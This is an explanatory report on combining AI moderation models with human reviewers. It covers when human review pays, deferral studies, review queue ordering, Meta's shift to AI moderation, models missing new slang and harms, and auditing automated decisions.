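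When a policy changes, the platform can edit the prompt and rerun the model on its stored posts within hours, but reviewers have to learn the new policy and judge a new sample before learned deferral can compare them with the model again. A delegation rule can stay in place if the change doesn't affect it. If a platform starts to allow a slur when members of the targeted group use it about themselves, a moderator can suspend the rule for that word the same day and send all flagged posts that contain it to reviewers.

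## What human review adds, and how much of it there is

The thresholds in the running example are based on the assumption that reviewers correct every error they see. Real reviewers make mistakes too, so a platform needs to know when a review is still worth its cost.

### When review by a fallible person pays

Suppose the model has a probability *m* of being wrong about a post and a reviewer has a probability *h*. Acting on the model's verdict costs *m* × *C*<sub>error</sub> on average. Sending the post to the reviewer costs *C*<sub>review</sub> + *h* × *C*<sub>error</sub>. Review is cheaper when

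*m* − *h* > *C*<sub>review</sub> / *C*<sub>error</sub>

Chow's rule is the special case in which *h* is zero. The example model is wrong on 40% of the 500 escalated posts. If reviewers are wrong on 35% of them, the difference is 0.05, so a review pays for itself only if it costs less than a twentieth as much as an error. At the earlier prices of $0.50 for a review and $5 for an error, it costs a tenth as much:

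| Reviewers' error rate on the 500 posts | Errors avoided | Value of avoided errors | Cost of reviews | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
| 20% | 100 | $500 | $250 | $250 |
| 30% | 50 | $250 | $250 | $0 |
| 35% | 25 | $125 | $250 | −$125 |

The condition is even stricter for posts on which the model is more confident. The model is wrong on 12% of the 2,000 posts with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.98. With perfect reviewers, hiring enough people to review all of them was worthwhile. At these prices, it is worthwhile only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 2% of the posts. At a 5% error rate, the reviews would cost $1,000 and save $700.

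The difference between the two error rates also does not show how many decisions change. If the reviewers are wrong 35% of the time whether or not the model was right, they will correct 130 of its 200 errors and overturn 105 of its 300 correct decisions. To show that the reviewers' five-point advantage is not due to chance, the platform would need trusted labels for more than 700 escalated posts. Reviewers may have no advantage on posts that divide trained annotators, since GPT-4o matched the majority on such tweets about as often as another annotator would have.

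### People judging what a model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured how well people judge the cases a model defers to them. The task was to decide whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model deferred about 1% of the images. It was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

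The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was wrong on about half of them. When given no information about the model, participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual volunteers in the original wildlife project had been right on about 96% of images overall. The two groups were different people, so the difficulty of the images may not explain the whole gap, but accuracy on an ordinary queue is a poor guide to accuracy on an escalated one.

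Each participant saw a quarter of the images with no message, a quarter with a note that the model had deferred, a quarter with the model's verdict, and a quarter with both the note and the verdict. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| "Deferred" only | 61.9% |
| Verdict only | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

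Bondi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who knew the model had deferred concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Showing people the model's verdict did harm because they followed it most when they were unsure. Seeing the verdict alone lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, to 41.9%, on images the model had got wrong, and raised it by 5.1 points on images the model had got right.

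By these figures, showing reviewers the model's verdict would raise average accuracy if the model is wrong on fewer than about 37% of the escalated items. It would still be a bad idea for a platform that pays reviewers to catch the model's errors, because seeing the verdict makes reviewers less accurate on the items the model got wrong.

People also tended to misjudge the same images as the model. Without seeing the model's verdict, participants were right on 66.3% of the images it got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Reviewers with the same rates on the example platform would correct 101 of the model's 200 errors and overturn 101 of its 300 correct decisions. After 500 reviews, 200 posts would still have the wrong outcome, though not all the same ones as before.

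Trained moderators who know the policy and can open the whole conversation should do better than the people who judged grassland images in Bondi and colleagues' study. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact results to hold for other data or other levels of expertise. There is also evidence that a deferral notice can change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025) found that hiding unreliable AI predictions from clinicians partly undid the harm those predictions did to accuracy. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained missed more conditions that needed treatment. Moderators who react in the same way would leave more violations up. A platform can test for this by showing the notice on half of its queue and comparing the two halves on false alarms and misses separately.

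### Measuring the model and the moderators together

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, treated the model and its moderators as one system with a fixed review budget. If moderators are always right, the accuracy of the system is

accuracy of the model + share of posts reviewed × share of reviewed posts that the model got wrong

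Review efficiency is the share of reviewed posts that the model got wrong. If moderators make no mistakes, review raises accuracy by the fraction of posts reviewed times the review efficiency. The example model is right on 94.85% of posts, so reviewing 5% of posts at an efficiency of 40% raises accuracy to 96.85%. If moderators do make mistakes, the efficiency is replaced by *m* − *h*, where *m* is the model's error rate on the reviewed posts and *h* is the moderators' error rate on the same posts. With moderators who are wrong on 35% of the posts they see, accuracy rises to only 95.1%.

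The team compared two ways to choose comments for review. Review by toxicity takes the comments with the highest probability *p* of being toxic. Review by uncertainty takes those with the highest *p* × (1 − *p*), which peaks when *p* is 0.5. They trained versions of BERT on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. They varied the share of comments sent for review from 0.1% to 20%.

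Choosing comments for review by the model's uncertainty worked better at every review budget on the main measure, which is how well the combined system separates toxic from harmless comments over all possible cut-offs. On Wikipedia, switching to this method helped more than switching between any of the models. At smaller budgets, it also found more errors per review.

As the budget grew, however, review by toxicity became the more efficient of the two. This happened at a smaller budget on the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments were toxic. A platform that has already set its cut-off should give this result more weight than the main measure, because efficiency alone determines how many errors remain for a given model and budget.

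In the running example, 485 of the model's 755 flags are false alarms, so 500 flags picked at random would include about 321 errors. The 500 decisions with the lowest confidence include only 200 errors. Review by toxicity does badly on a small budget because it starts with the flags most likely to be right. On a larger budget, it reaches the doubtful flags, most of which are wrong. Correcting confidence for the base rate, as described earlier, moves those flags up the queue without ignoring the violations the model missed.

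The best order for review also depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. If only a moderator can remove a post, unreviewed posts stay up, and the chance of an error on one is the chance that it breaks the rules. Ranking posts by probable error is then the same as ranking them by toxicity.

Kivlichan and colleagues used simulated moderators who always chose the correct label. They leave tests with real moderators to future work, and note that some texts may be harder to judge than others in ways the model can't anticipate.

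### How far the available staff would go

Tonneau and colleagues, whose labelled tweets supplied the 0.29% base rate for hate speech used earlier, also simulated a system in which a model ranks tweets and people decide which to remove. Moderators worked down a ranking that combined each tweet's hate score with its engagement (likes, replies and shares) in the ten minutes after posting. The researchers measured the share of engagement with hateful tweets that moderation would prevent, using engagement as a proxy for the number of people who would see them.

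With the number of moderators the platform reported for each language, the system prevented an average of 24.5% of this exposure across six languages. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result because of its tweet volume and weaker detection.

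The models could narrow the search for hateful tweets, but people would still need to check what they flagged. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. On a platform with 10,000 posts a day and the same share of hateful posts, reviewers who read the top 320 would find about 15 of the 29 hateful ones.

The simulation assumed a more labour-intensive review process than platforms probably use, so fewer moderators might achieve the same reduction. It also assumed that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, so it would overstate the reduction on a platform with a backlog. The staffing figures cover August to October 2023, about a year after the tweets, when the company had already changed owners, so 24.5% is not an estimate of what Twitter's staff could have done in 2022.

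The study also estimated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech, with reviewers paid $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices. Covering all eight languages studied would cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, or about $400 million at its 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. English alone would cost about 1.3% of revenue. German would cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech stays online because of how platforms allocate resources, since ranking and human review could remove much more of it. The estimate covers only hate speech in text, and platforms also have to pay to enforce their other policies.

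Reviewers also get through fewer items when a queue contains only difficult ones. Bondi and colleagues assumed that a person takes 5 to 10 seconds to review a hard photograph and about 1 second to review an easy one. If the example platform's figure of 500 reviews a day came from a mixed queue, and escalated posts take twice as long, its staff can review only 250 escalated posts a day.

### Which post to review first

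Equally likely errors can do very different amounts of harm. To estimate how much harm a review would prevent, a platform can multiply the chance that the model is wrong by the harm per view and the number of views still to come. The next table shows this estimate for three invented posts that the model left up, assuming the reviewer will be right.

| Post | Chance that the model is wrong | Harm per view | Views to come | Expected harm |
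|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible insult in a small group | 0.38 | 1 | 300 | 114 |
| Possible hate speech from a celebrity | 0.08 | 1 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Possible threat of violence | 0.03 | 50 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

A queue sorted by confidence would start with the insult, which matters least. Sorting by expected harm puts the threat first, but that can be the wrong order if posts have to wait. Suppose the celebrity's post loses half of its remaining views every two hours and the threat loses half every twelve. A reviewer can take one of them now and the other in four hours. Starting with the threat prevents 3,400 units of harm, while starting with the celebrity's post prevents about 3,980, because most of that post's remaining audience would see it during a four-hour wait. Lykouris and Weng's queue rule accounts for this kind of delay.

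Harm per view is a crude measure because a threat may do its worst damage when one person reads it. A platform might therefore give threats their own queue, however many people see them.

Platforms use such criteria, at least in their stated policies. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta considers how likely a post is to represent a serious threat and how likely it is to spread when deciding what to leave out of human review. Tonneau and colleagues found no sign of such prioritization on Twitter. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely than other hateful tweets to disappear within five months, and the hateful tweets with the most early engagement were, if anything, the least likely to disappear.

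Ranking posts from different detection systems in one queue also requires their scores to be comparable. Suppose 60% of the posts that a nudity classifier scores at 0.8 are violations, but only 20% of the posts that a harassment classifier scores at 0.8 are. Sorting by raw score would rank the two groups equally. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula et al., 2022) describes how Meta combined many models' scores into a single ranking for human review, giving more influence to the models whose scores had proved more reliable. Reliability changes as violations change, so the system keeps adjusting the calibration with a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its own choices.

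### Meta's move from reviewers to language models

Meta has published more than most companies about using confidence to decide what people review. In May 2025, its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* disclosed that language models were taking some posts out of review queues when the company was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. This is selective prediction in one direction, because the model can clear a post without human review but people still decide the rest.

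This could be very effective on the example platform. Suppose a stronger model cleared 255 of the 755 flags and was wrong about five of them. Reviewers could then check all 500 remaining flags. If they made no mistakes, the platform would be left with 35 errors a day: the five wrongly cleared posts and the 30 violations that were never flagged. If reviewers were wrong on 10% of the flags they checked, they would add another 50 errors.

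Meta publishes the share of its removals that were correct, a figure that leaves out violating posts that were wrongly cleared. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives about 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026. Removals therefore did not become less accurate overall as language models took on more of the work. But the average can hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

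In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would rely less on outside contractors for content moderation and deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years. People would still decide appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently outperforms existing methods.

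By June, Meta had automated about half of its reviews and planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also limits the target to certain types of content. The headline of Hutchinson's article refers to replacing 90% of review staff, but the figure in the article is for review tasks.

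In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was causing serious mistakes. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month, though the group may have become better at finding cases, and some takedowns may have been justified.

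Harrison Dupré reports that Meta replied with the figure quoted earlier, 13% fewer mistakes than people, and said its new systems also found 10% more violations. Meta had already given both figures in June, according to The Decoder, so they don't show whether anything changed as the systems took over more of the work.

The employees and the company could both be right. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 5% of 9,500 ordinary posts and 30% of 500 hard ones, a total of 625 errors. An AI system with 13% fewer errors would make about 544, and it could be wrong on about 3.6% of the ordinary posts and 40% of the hard ones. Letting the system decide everything would then result in 81 fewer errors overall but 50 more on the hard posts, where the employees say the problems are. If people reviewed the hard posts and the system decided the rest, there would be about 494 errors, fewer than either would make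 alone.

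## New slang and new kinds of harm

If a model has not learned a word's new meaning, it will often classify a post that uses the word that way as ordinary, with high confidence, so the post stays up and never reaches a reviewer.

### A word with two meanings

Some young people use "acoustic" as a mocking word for "autistic". Suppose someone posts "keep acoustic kids out of our school" on a platform that forbids calls to exclude people because of a disability, and the platform's model finished training before this use spread. The model's probability of a violation then depends on how much weight, *q*, it gives to the new meaning:

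P(violation) = *q* × P(violation | new meaning) + (1 − *q*) × P(violation | old meaning)

Suppose the probability of a violation is 0.95 under the new meaning and 0.005 under the old one. The table uses invented values of *q* to show the effect of adding a definition to the prompt.

| Prompt | Weight on the new meaning | Probability of a violation | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 0.005 | 0.01 | Leave up | 0.99 |
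| Policy and definition | 0.98 | 0.93 | Remove | 0.93 |

Without the definition, the post would escape review even if the platform had enough staff to check every decision with confidence below 0.98. The confidence would fall below the usual threshold of 0.90 only if the model gave the new meaning a weight of about 10%, which would require some existing information about that meaning. Temperature scaling wouldn't move the post up the queue, and running the model five times would rarely produce a different answer.

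### Four kinds of change

New slang is only one of the changes that can make a model out of date. The last column of this table gives the likely effect of each kind of change, though nobody has measured these effects directly.

| What is new | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A word | "skibidi" | Confidence may fall because the word is unfamiliar |
| A meaning of an old word | "gammon", a kind of ham and now also a political insult | The model applies the old meaning with high confidence |
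| An event or target | Abuse of Asian people during the Covid-19 pandemic | The model catches general insults but misses references to the event |
| A harm the policy doesn't name | Fake sexual images of classmates, under a policy written before AI could make them | The model correctly finds no violation of the written policy |

New meanings are hard to handle with a list of banned words because the old meanings remain in use. For example, a rule that removed every post containing "snowflake" would also remove many posts about the weather. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled 19 such English words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". The words have 117 meanings between them, of which 44 are derogatory.

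### Tests on later posts

The oldest evidence comes from classifiers tested on posts written after their training data. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compared random splits of abusive post datasets, which put posts from every period into both the training and test sets, with chronological splits, which train on older posts and test on newer ones. Chronological splits reduced performance more for datasets that covered a long period or that researchers had collected with keywords about specific events. Most of the drop came from changes in topic, though the study did not examine other changes in language. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which hate speech classifiers lost more than 10–15% of their F1 score on posts from a distant period.

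In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The researchers conclude that models do not keep up with changes in hate speech.

Most of GPT-4o's decline probably reflects a drop in the share of hateful posts rather than new language. F1 for hateful posts falls as they become rarer, even if the model's miss and false alarm rates stay the same. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labelled every post as acceptable. If so, its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. The published scores also imply that GPT-4o missed about 19% of hateful posts in both years, while its false alarm rate rose from about 31% to 36%. If neither rate had changed, its F1 would still have dropped to about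 0.63. All the posts were also older than GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, so the test provides little evidence about how it handles language that appeared after training.

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a new word, such as "doomscrolling", and the other used an established word with the same meaning. Both sentences in a pair should get the same verdict, but GPT-4o gave different verdicts on 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, because the team used each model's default settings.

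GPT-4o's verdict changed on 6.5% of the pairs with entirely new words or phrases, 11.4% of those with blends of existing words and 8.5% of those with new meanings. The last figure seems to represent only four changes in 47 pairs, so the experiment can't show which type is hardest. Most of the words aren't insults, so the experiment tests whether an unfamiliar word changes the verdict, not whether the model recognises a new slur.

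### Tests of slang and new words

*KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of new Korean words, found that commercial models could define 34.7% of the words that appeared before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those that appeared after it. Models with later cutoffs did better on words of every age. But each of five models could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, probably because few texts had used them yet. A platform therefore can't assume that a model knows all the slang that existed when its training ended.

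*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024. The models' definitions were worse for newer words. GPT-5.4 did best, averaging 7.5 out of 10. The benchmark leaves out expressions that only one group uses, as well as new meanings of old words, because it is hard to tell when those meanings first appeared. Both are common in slang, so moderation may be harder than these results suggest.

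Other languages show similar gaps. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (2025) found that models were much worse at working out the meaning of Chinese buzzwords from users' posts if the buzzwords were absent from their training data. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) tested English dog whistles, expressions with an innocent meaning for most readers and a hateful one for insiders. The models could not reliably identify and explain them, although every model did better than the human baseline. Models sometimes correctly detected a dog whistle in a sentence but identified the wrong words as the dog whistle.

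In the study closest to moderation, *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use online. They asked four models, as well as 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators, what each expression meant, how its meaning changed with context, and what harm it could do.

| Group | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
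|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models misread "is it acoustic" as neutral. They also missed the mockery in "let him cook", which can be praise or ridicule depending on the gaming chat. The prompt told the models to look for safety concerns, so they might miss more in ordinary moderation. The young users had an advantage, because the researchers scored the models' answers against interpretations that young users had validated. The models are also old, and newer ones can probably interpret many of these expressions.

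The moderators' results are a bigger problem for confidence-based routing. If a model did escalate a post with new slang, a moderator who recognises the harm in 38% of such expressions would often leave the post up. The platform would then record the model's mistake as a correct decision.

### What happens to confidence

All of these tests measured accuracy, F1 or the quality of definitions, not confidence. They show that models make mistakes on new language, but not that models are confident when they make them. The claim that models are confident in these mistakes is based on the reasoning in the "acoustic" example and on the general overconfidence that Hu measured on ordinary test items.

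One test did measure confidence on altered text, but the alterations were typos, capital letters and missing text, not new slang. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) used Laya, the small decision model from an earlier comparison with GPT-6 Sol. Putting the text in capitals lowered Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. If the model was overconfident throughout, its confidence fell by about 9 points, half as much as its accuracy. A correction fitted on the normal text reduced the error on the capitals to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitals reduced it to 0.116. Like Liu and colleagues' results on guard models, this suggests that a correction fitted on one kind of text only partly works on another.

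Laya's confidence may have fallen because capital letters look unusual. "Keep acoustic kids out of our school" uses "acoustic" as slang for "autistic", but it contains only common words, so there is less reason to expect confidence to drop.

### Harms missing from the training data

Guard models learn from examples of particular harms, so they may miss a new kind of harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this by comparing a small guard model trained without any examples of four harms with one trained on all the examples. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

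| Harm | In the training data | Removed from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The model handled three of the four harms almost as well without training examples of them. Copyright was the exception. If each score covers only harmful prompts, the share of copyright violations it caught fell from about 77% to 45%. Requests for help with violence or fraud probably resemble other harmful requests in the training data, whereas a request to copy a book can look like any other request for text. A platform should therefore worry most about new harms that look like ordinary activity.

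Guard models' performance also varies a lot between areas they supposedly cover. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them in eight areas and found that each did well in some and badly in others. Hu also found more misses when content fell outside a guard model's documented categories.

Recognising that a harm belongs to no existing category is harder still. *ProGuard* (2025) deleted half of the categories from several safety policies and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to assign the content to a remaining category even when it fitted none of them. A model trained for the task did much better, but the paper still describes the task as highly challenging. Adding an "other harm" option will therefore probably not be enough to find new harms. These studies of guard models, too, measured accuracy rather than confidence.

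### Distance from known examples

A platform can look for unfamiliar posts by comparing each one with the posts it has already labelled. A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* used it to compare its test prompts with its training prompts. When the two sets came from different datasets, AEGIS and WildGuard, 43% of the test prompts had a similarity below 0.1 to even the closest training prompt, and 93% were below 0.3.

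These prompts were mostly unlike the training data but contained nothing new to the language. A platform that reviewed every post scoring below 0.1 could easily send its reviewers thousands a day. The method works better for new words, because the software can look for words that have suddenly become common and are missing from the labelled posts.

The method misses almost all new meanings of existing words. Without common words such as "of" and "our", the example post contains "keep", "acoustic", "kids" and "school". It shares three of those words with a labelled post that says "keep disabled kids out of our school". The two posts contain five different words in total, so their similarity is 0.6 and the new post looks familiar. The closest labelled post here is a violation, which could be a useful warning, but an insult such as "he's so acoustic" would have no labelled violation close to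 it.

Many systems instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This helps them recognize paraphrases. But if the model that produces the embeddings has learned only the old meaning of "acoustic", it will tend to place posts that use the word as an insult near posts about music.

### Disagreement between models of different dates

A newer model's training data may include a word that an older model's does not, so posts that the two models classify differently are worth examining. Older research gives some support for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar text. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested several ways to measure uncertainty in a classifier of newsgroup posts. On text that differed from the training data, only ensembles, which average several separately trained copies of a model, gave consistently higher uncertainty.

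*From Ground Trust to Truth* (Yu, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of five classifiers, trained on data collected no later than March 2022, with those of three language models given several prompts. Both groups judged 9.28 million Korean comments about political news from 2024. The classifiers labelled 60% of comments about the presidential office offensive, the language models labelled 80% offensive, and the two groups disagreed on 24%. These figures imply that about 22% of these comments were flagged only by the language models and about 2% only by the classifiers.

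Nobody labelled the comments by hand, so the study can't show which group was right. The language models may recognise more recent insults, but they may also flag too much, as the models in Lu and colleagues' tests did on disputed tweets. The groups differ in more than their dates, since the language models received definitions and summaries of the articles.

If two models disagreed on 24% of posts on the example platform, reviewing every disagreement would mean reading 2,400 posts a day. It would be more practical to list the words that appear unusually often in those posts and have someone who knows current slang check the top of the list. This method catches language that became common between the two models' training cutoffs but misses anything newer than both.

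### Current definitions in the prompt

The most direct remedy for a new meaning is to tell the model about it. The platform keeps a glossary, and its software adds an entry to the prompt whenever a post contains a listed word:

> "Acoustic" usually describes sound or a musical instrument. Some people also use it as a mocking word for "autistic". Decide from the post which meaning applies.

The entry needs both meanings. Otherwise the model might start to flag posts about guitars.

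Models seem to interpret new expressions well when given definitions. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) invented ten expressions, including "to send one's LLM" for something not worth one's time, and defined them in GPT-4o's prompt. The model correctly interpreted new uses of all ten. This was a small test with harmless expressions, but GPT-4o could not have learned them in training.

Examples of a word in use help less than definitions. In *KoAGE*, one sentence containing the word raised the share of correct definitions by about 20 points, but commercial models still could not define two-thirds of the words that appeared after their cutoff. In *KoNeoBench*, usage examples raised GPT-5.4's average score from 7.5 to 8.7 out of 10 and narrowed the gap between older and newer words. A platform can therefore expect some improvement from retrieving recent posts that contain an unfamiliar word, even before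 anyone has defined it.

A platform can also lower the model's confidence on posts with words whose meaning may have changed. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) tried something similar with factual questions, lowering a model's confidence in answers that were probably out of date. Updating the documents the model searched improved accuracy more, but lowering confidence improved calibration more. If 40 posts a day on the example platform contain "acoustic", sending them all to reviewers would take 8% of review capacity. Reviewers could handle that for a week or two while someone writes and tests a definition, but not for dozens of words at once.

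Neither approach helps with a word that nobody has noticed. A definition also doesn't help when a post is ambiguous even to people who know both meanings.

### Amended policy text

If the policy doesn't name a harm, the platform needs to add a rule for it to the prompt. This can work even when the policy is long. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model trained to apply policies written by its users. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, the 8-billion-parameter version gave the right verdict on 88.4% of test examples. Across all policy lengths, it identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of examples.

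Other models may keep applying the categories they learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee the model will change its judgments. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guard models on 28 policy variants and found that existing models remained unreliable when the policy changed.

Before relying on a policy amendment, a platform can test whether the model applies it. The platform collects posts whose correct verdict changes under the new rule, along with similar posts whose verdict should stay the same, and runs the model on both groups with the old and new policy. If the verdict should change on 50 posts but changes on only 20, the model is largely failing to apply the amendment, and the platform should send posts on that subject to human reviewers until it has better wording or a different model.

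Amending the policy can help a model catch harms that people have already recognised, but it can't teach the model what a word means. A new rule against mocking autistic people would make no difference to how the model classifies "he's so acoustic" if it still interprets "acoustic" as referring to sound.

### Alerts from reports and appeals

Users may notice new language before anyone at the platform does. The young users in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised the possible harm in 92% of the expressions, far more than the moderators or the models. User reports can reveal new words, new meanings and harms missing from the policy, including in posts that the model left up with 0.99 confidence.

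If reviewers judge each report separately, they may dismiss many valid ones. Suppose users report 12 posts in one week that use "acoustic" as an insult. Reviewers who recognise the insult 38% of the time would uphold four or five of the reports and dismiss the rest, possibly without anyone noticing that the reports were connected.

The platform can instead count reported posts by word, whether or not reviewers upheld the reports. If 280 posts a week contain "acoustic" and users normally report 0.5% of them, the platform should expect one or two reported posts. Twelve would occur by chance about once in 30 million weeks if the reports were independent, so an alert at that level would rarely be false even with 50,000 words to watch. But one argument between users can produce many reports, so the platform should also check how many different people made them. Someone who knows the slang can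 then read the posts together.

Appeals can reveal when a word has become less harmful. If users keep winning appeals over posts that contain it, the word may have acquired a harmless meaning, or the group it was once used to insult may have started using it about itself.

User reports miss harm that nobody complains about, such as insults in a group where everyone approves of them. Young users may also not report harm. In Mehta and Giunchiglia's study, 76% were reluctant to discuss worrying online experiences with their parents, and they may be just as reluctant to contact a platform. Random checks of automated decisions don't depend on complaints, but they rarely find a word that appears in only a few posts a day.

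When an alert leads to a new glossary entry, the platform can rerun the model on the past month's posts that contain the word. For "acoustic", that would be about 1,200 posts. Reviewers would need to see only the posts whose verdicts changed, and their decisions would show whether the definition works.

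## Auditing automated decisions

To find out how often the model is wrong when it acts alone, a platform can pick automated decisions at random and have people judge the same posts. User reports and appeals don't show this rate because they reveal only the errors that somebody complains about. The review queue doesn't show it either, because it contains only posts on which the model had low confidence.

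### A random sample every week

In the running example, the model decides 9,500 posts a day on its own and gets 315 of them (3.3%) wrong. Checking 50 of these decisions a day takes 350 of the week's 3,500 reviews and should find about 12 errors. That number will vary by chance, so the platform has to decide in advance how many errors would trigger an alarm. The alarm levels in the table are set so that a model whose error rate hasn't changed would reach them in at most 5% of audits. The last column gives the error rate that would trigger the alarm in 80% of audits.

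| Audit | Share of review capacity | Errors expected | Alarm level | Error rate it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 a day for one week | 5% | 6 | 11 | 7.7% |
| 50 a day for one week | 10% | 12 | 18 | 6.1% |
| 100 a day for one week | 20% | 23 | 32 | 5.2% |
| 50 a day for four weeks | 10% | 46 | 59 | 4.7% |

By checking 50 automated decisions a day, the platform would usually notice within a week if errors nearly doubled, from 315 a day to about 580. Detecting a rise to about 440 would take four weeks. Weekly audits would also produce two or three false alarms a year, so the platform should respond to an alarm by first checking a larger sample.

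The audit uses reviews that would otherwise go to escalated posts. Each day, 50 posts with confidence just under 0.90 would drop out of the queue, and between 12% and 40% of the decisions on these posts are probably wrong. Reviewers would therefore miss the chance to correct 6 to 20 errors a day, while the audit would find fewer than two.

A sample of all automated decisions is also slow to reveal new errors among the most confident decisions. If errors above 0.98 confidence tripled from 75 to 225 a day, the overall error rate would rise only to 4.9%, and a weekly audit of 350 posts would trigger an alert about 45% of the time. Taking all 350 posts from above 0.98 would increase that chance to about 82%, but the platform would learn nothing about the decisions between 0.90 and 0.98. It could alternate between the two samples.

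Reviewers should not see the model's decision, because seeing it made people worse at catching the model's errors in Bondi and colleagues' experiment. Mixing the audited posts into the ordinary queue also helps, because reviewers who know a post comes from the audit may expect it to be acceptable and read it less carefully.

Reviewers make mistakes in audits too. If they are wrong on a random 2% of posts, they will disagree with the model on 5.2% of the sample, and more than a third of those disagreements will be reviewer errors. Having a second person check every disagreement adds only about 18 reviews a week, but it doesn't uncover posts where the first reviewer and the model made the same mistake.

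### Escalations, overturned verdicts and appeals

A platform can also monitor its escalation rate, which is available immediately because it needs no extra reviews or labels. If 5% of 10,000 daily posts normally go to reviewers, random variation alone would produce between about 457 and 543 escalations on most days. A count of 600 at normal volume suggests harder content or a change in the model. A platform that always reviews the 500 posts with the lowest confidence has a constant escalation rate, so it should track the confidence of the 500th post instead.

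The overturn rate is the share of escalated posts on which the reviewer rejects the model's verdict, 40% in the example. A fall to 20% could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have started to copy its verdicts. It could also mean that confidence has become worse at ranking errors. In that case the model might still make 515 errors a day, but 415 of them would now go through automatically. The audit helps to separate these explanations:

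| Escalation rate | Overturn rate | Errors in the audit | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Steady | More difficult posts, which need more reviewers |
| Down | Steady | Up | The model is more confident but no more accurate |
| Steady | Down | Up | Confidence ranks errors less well |
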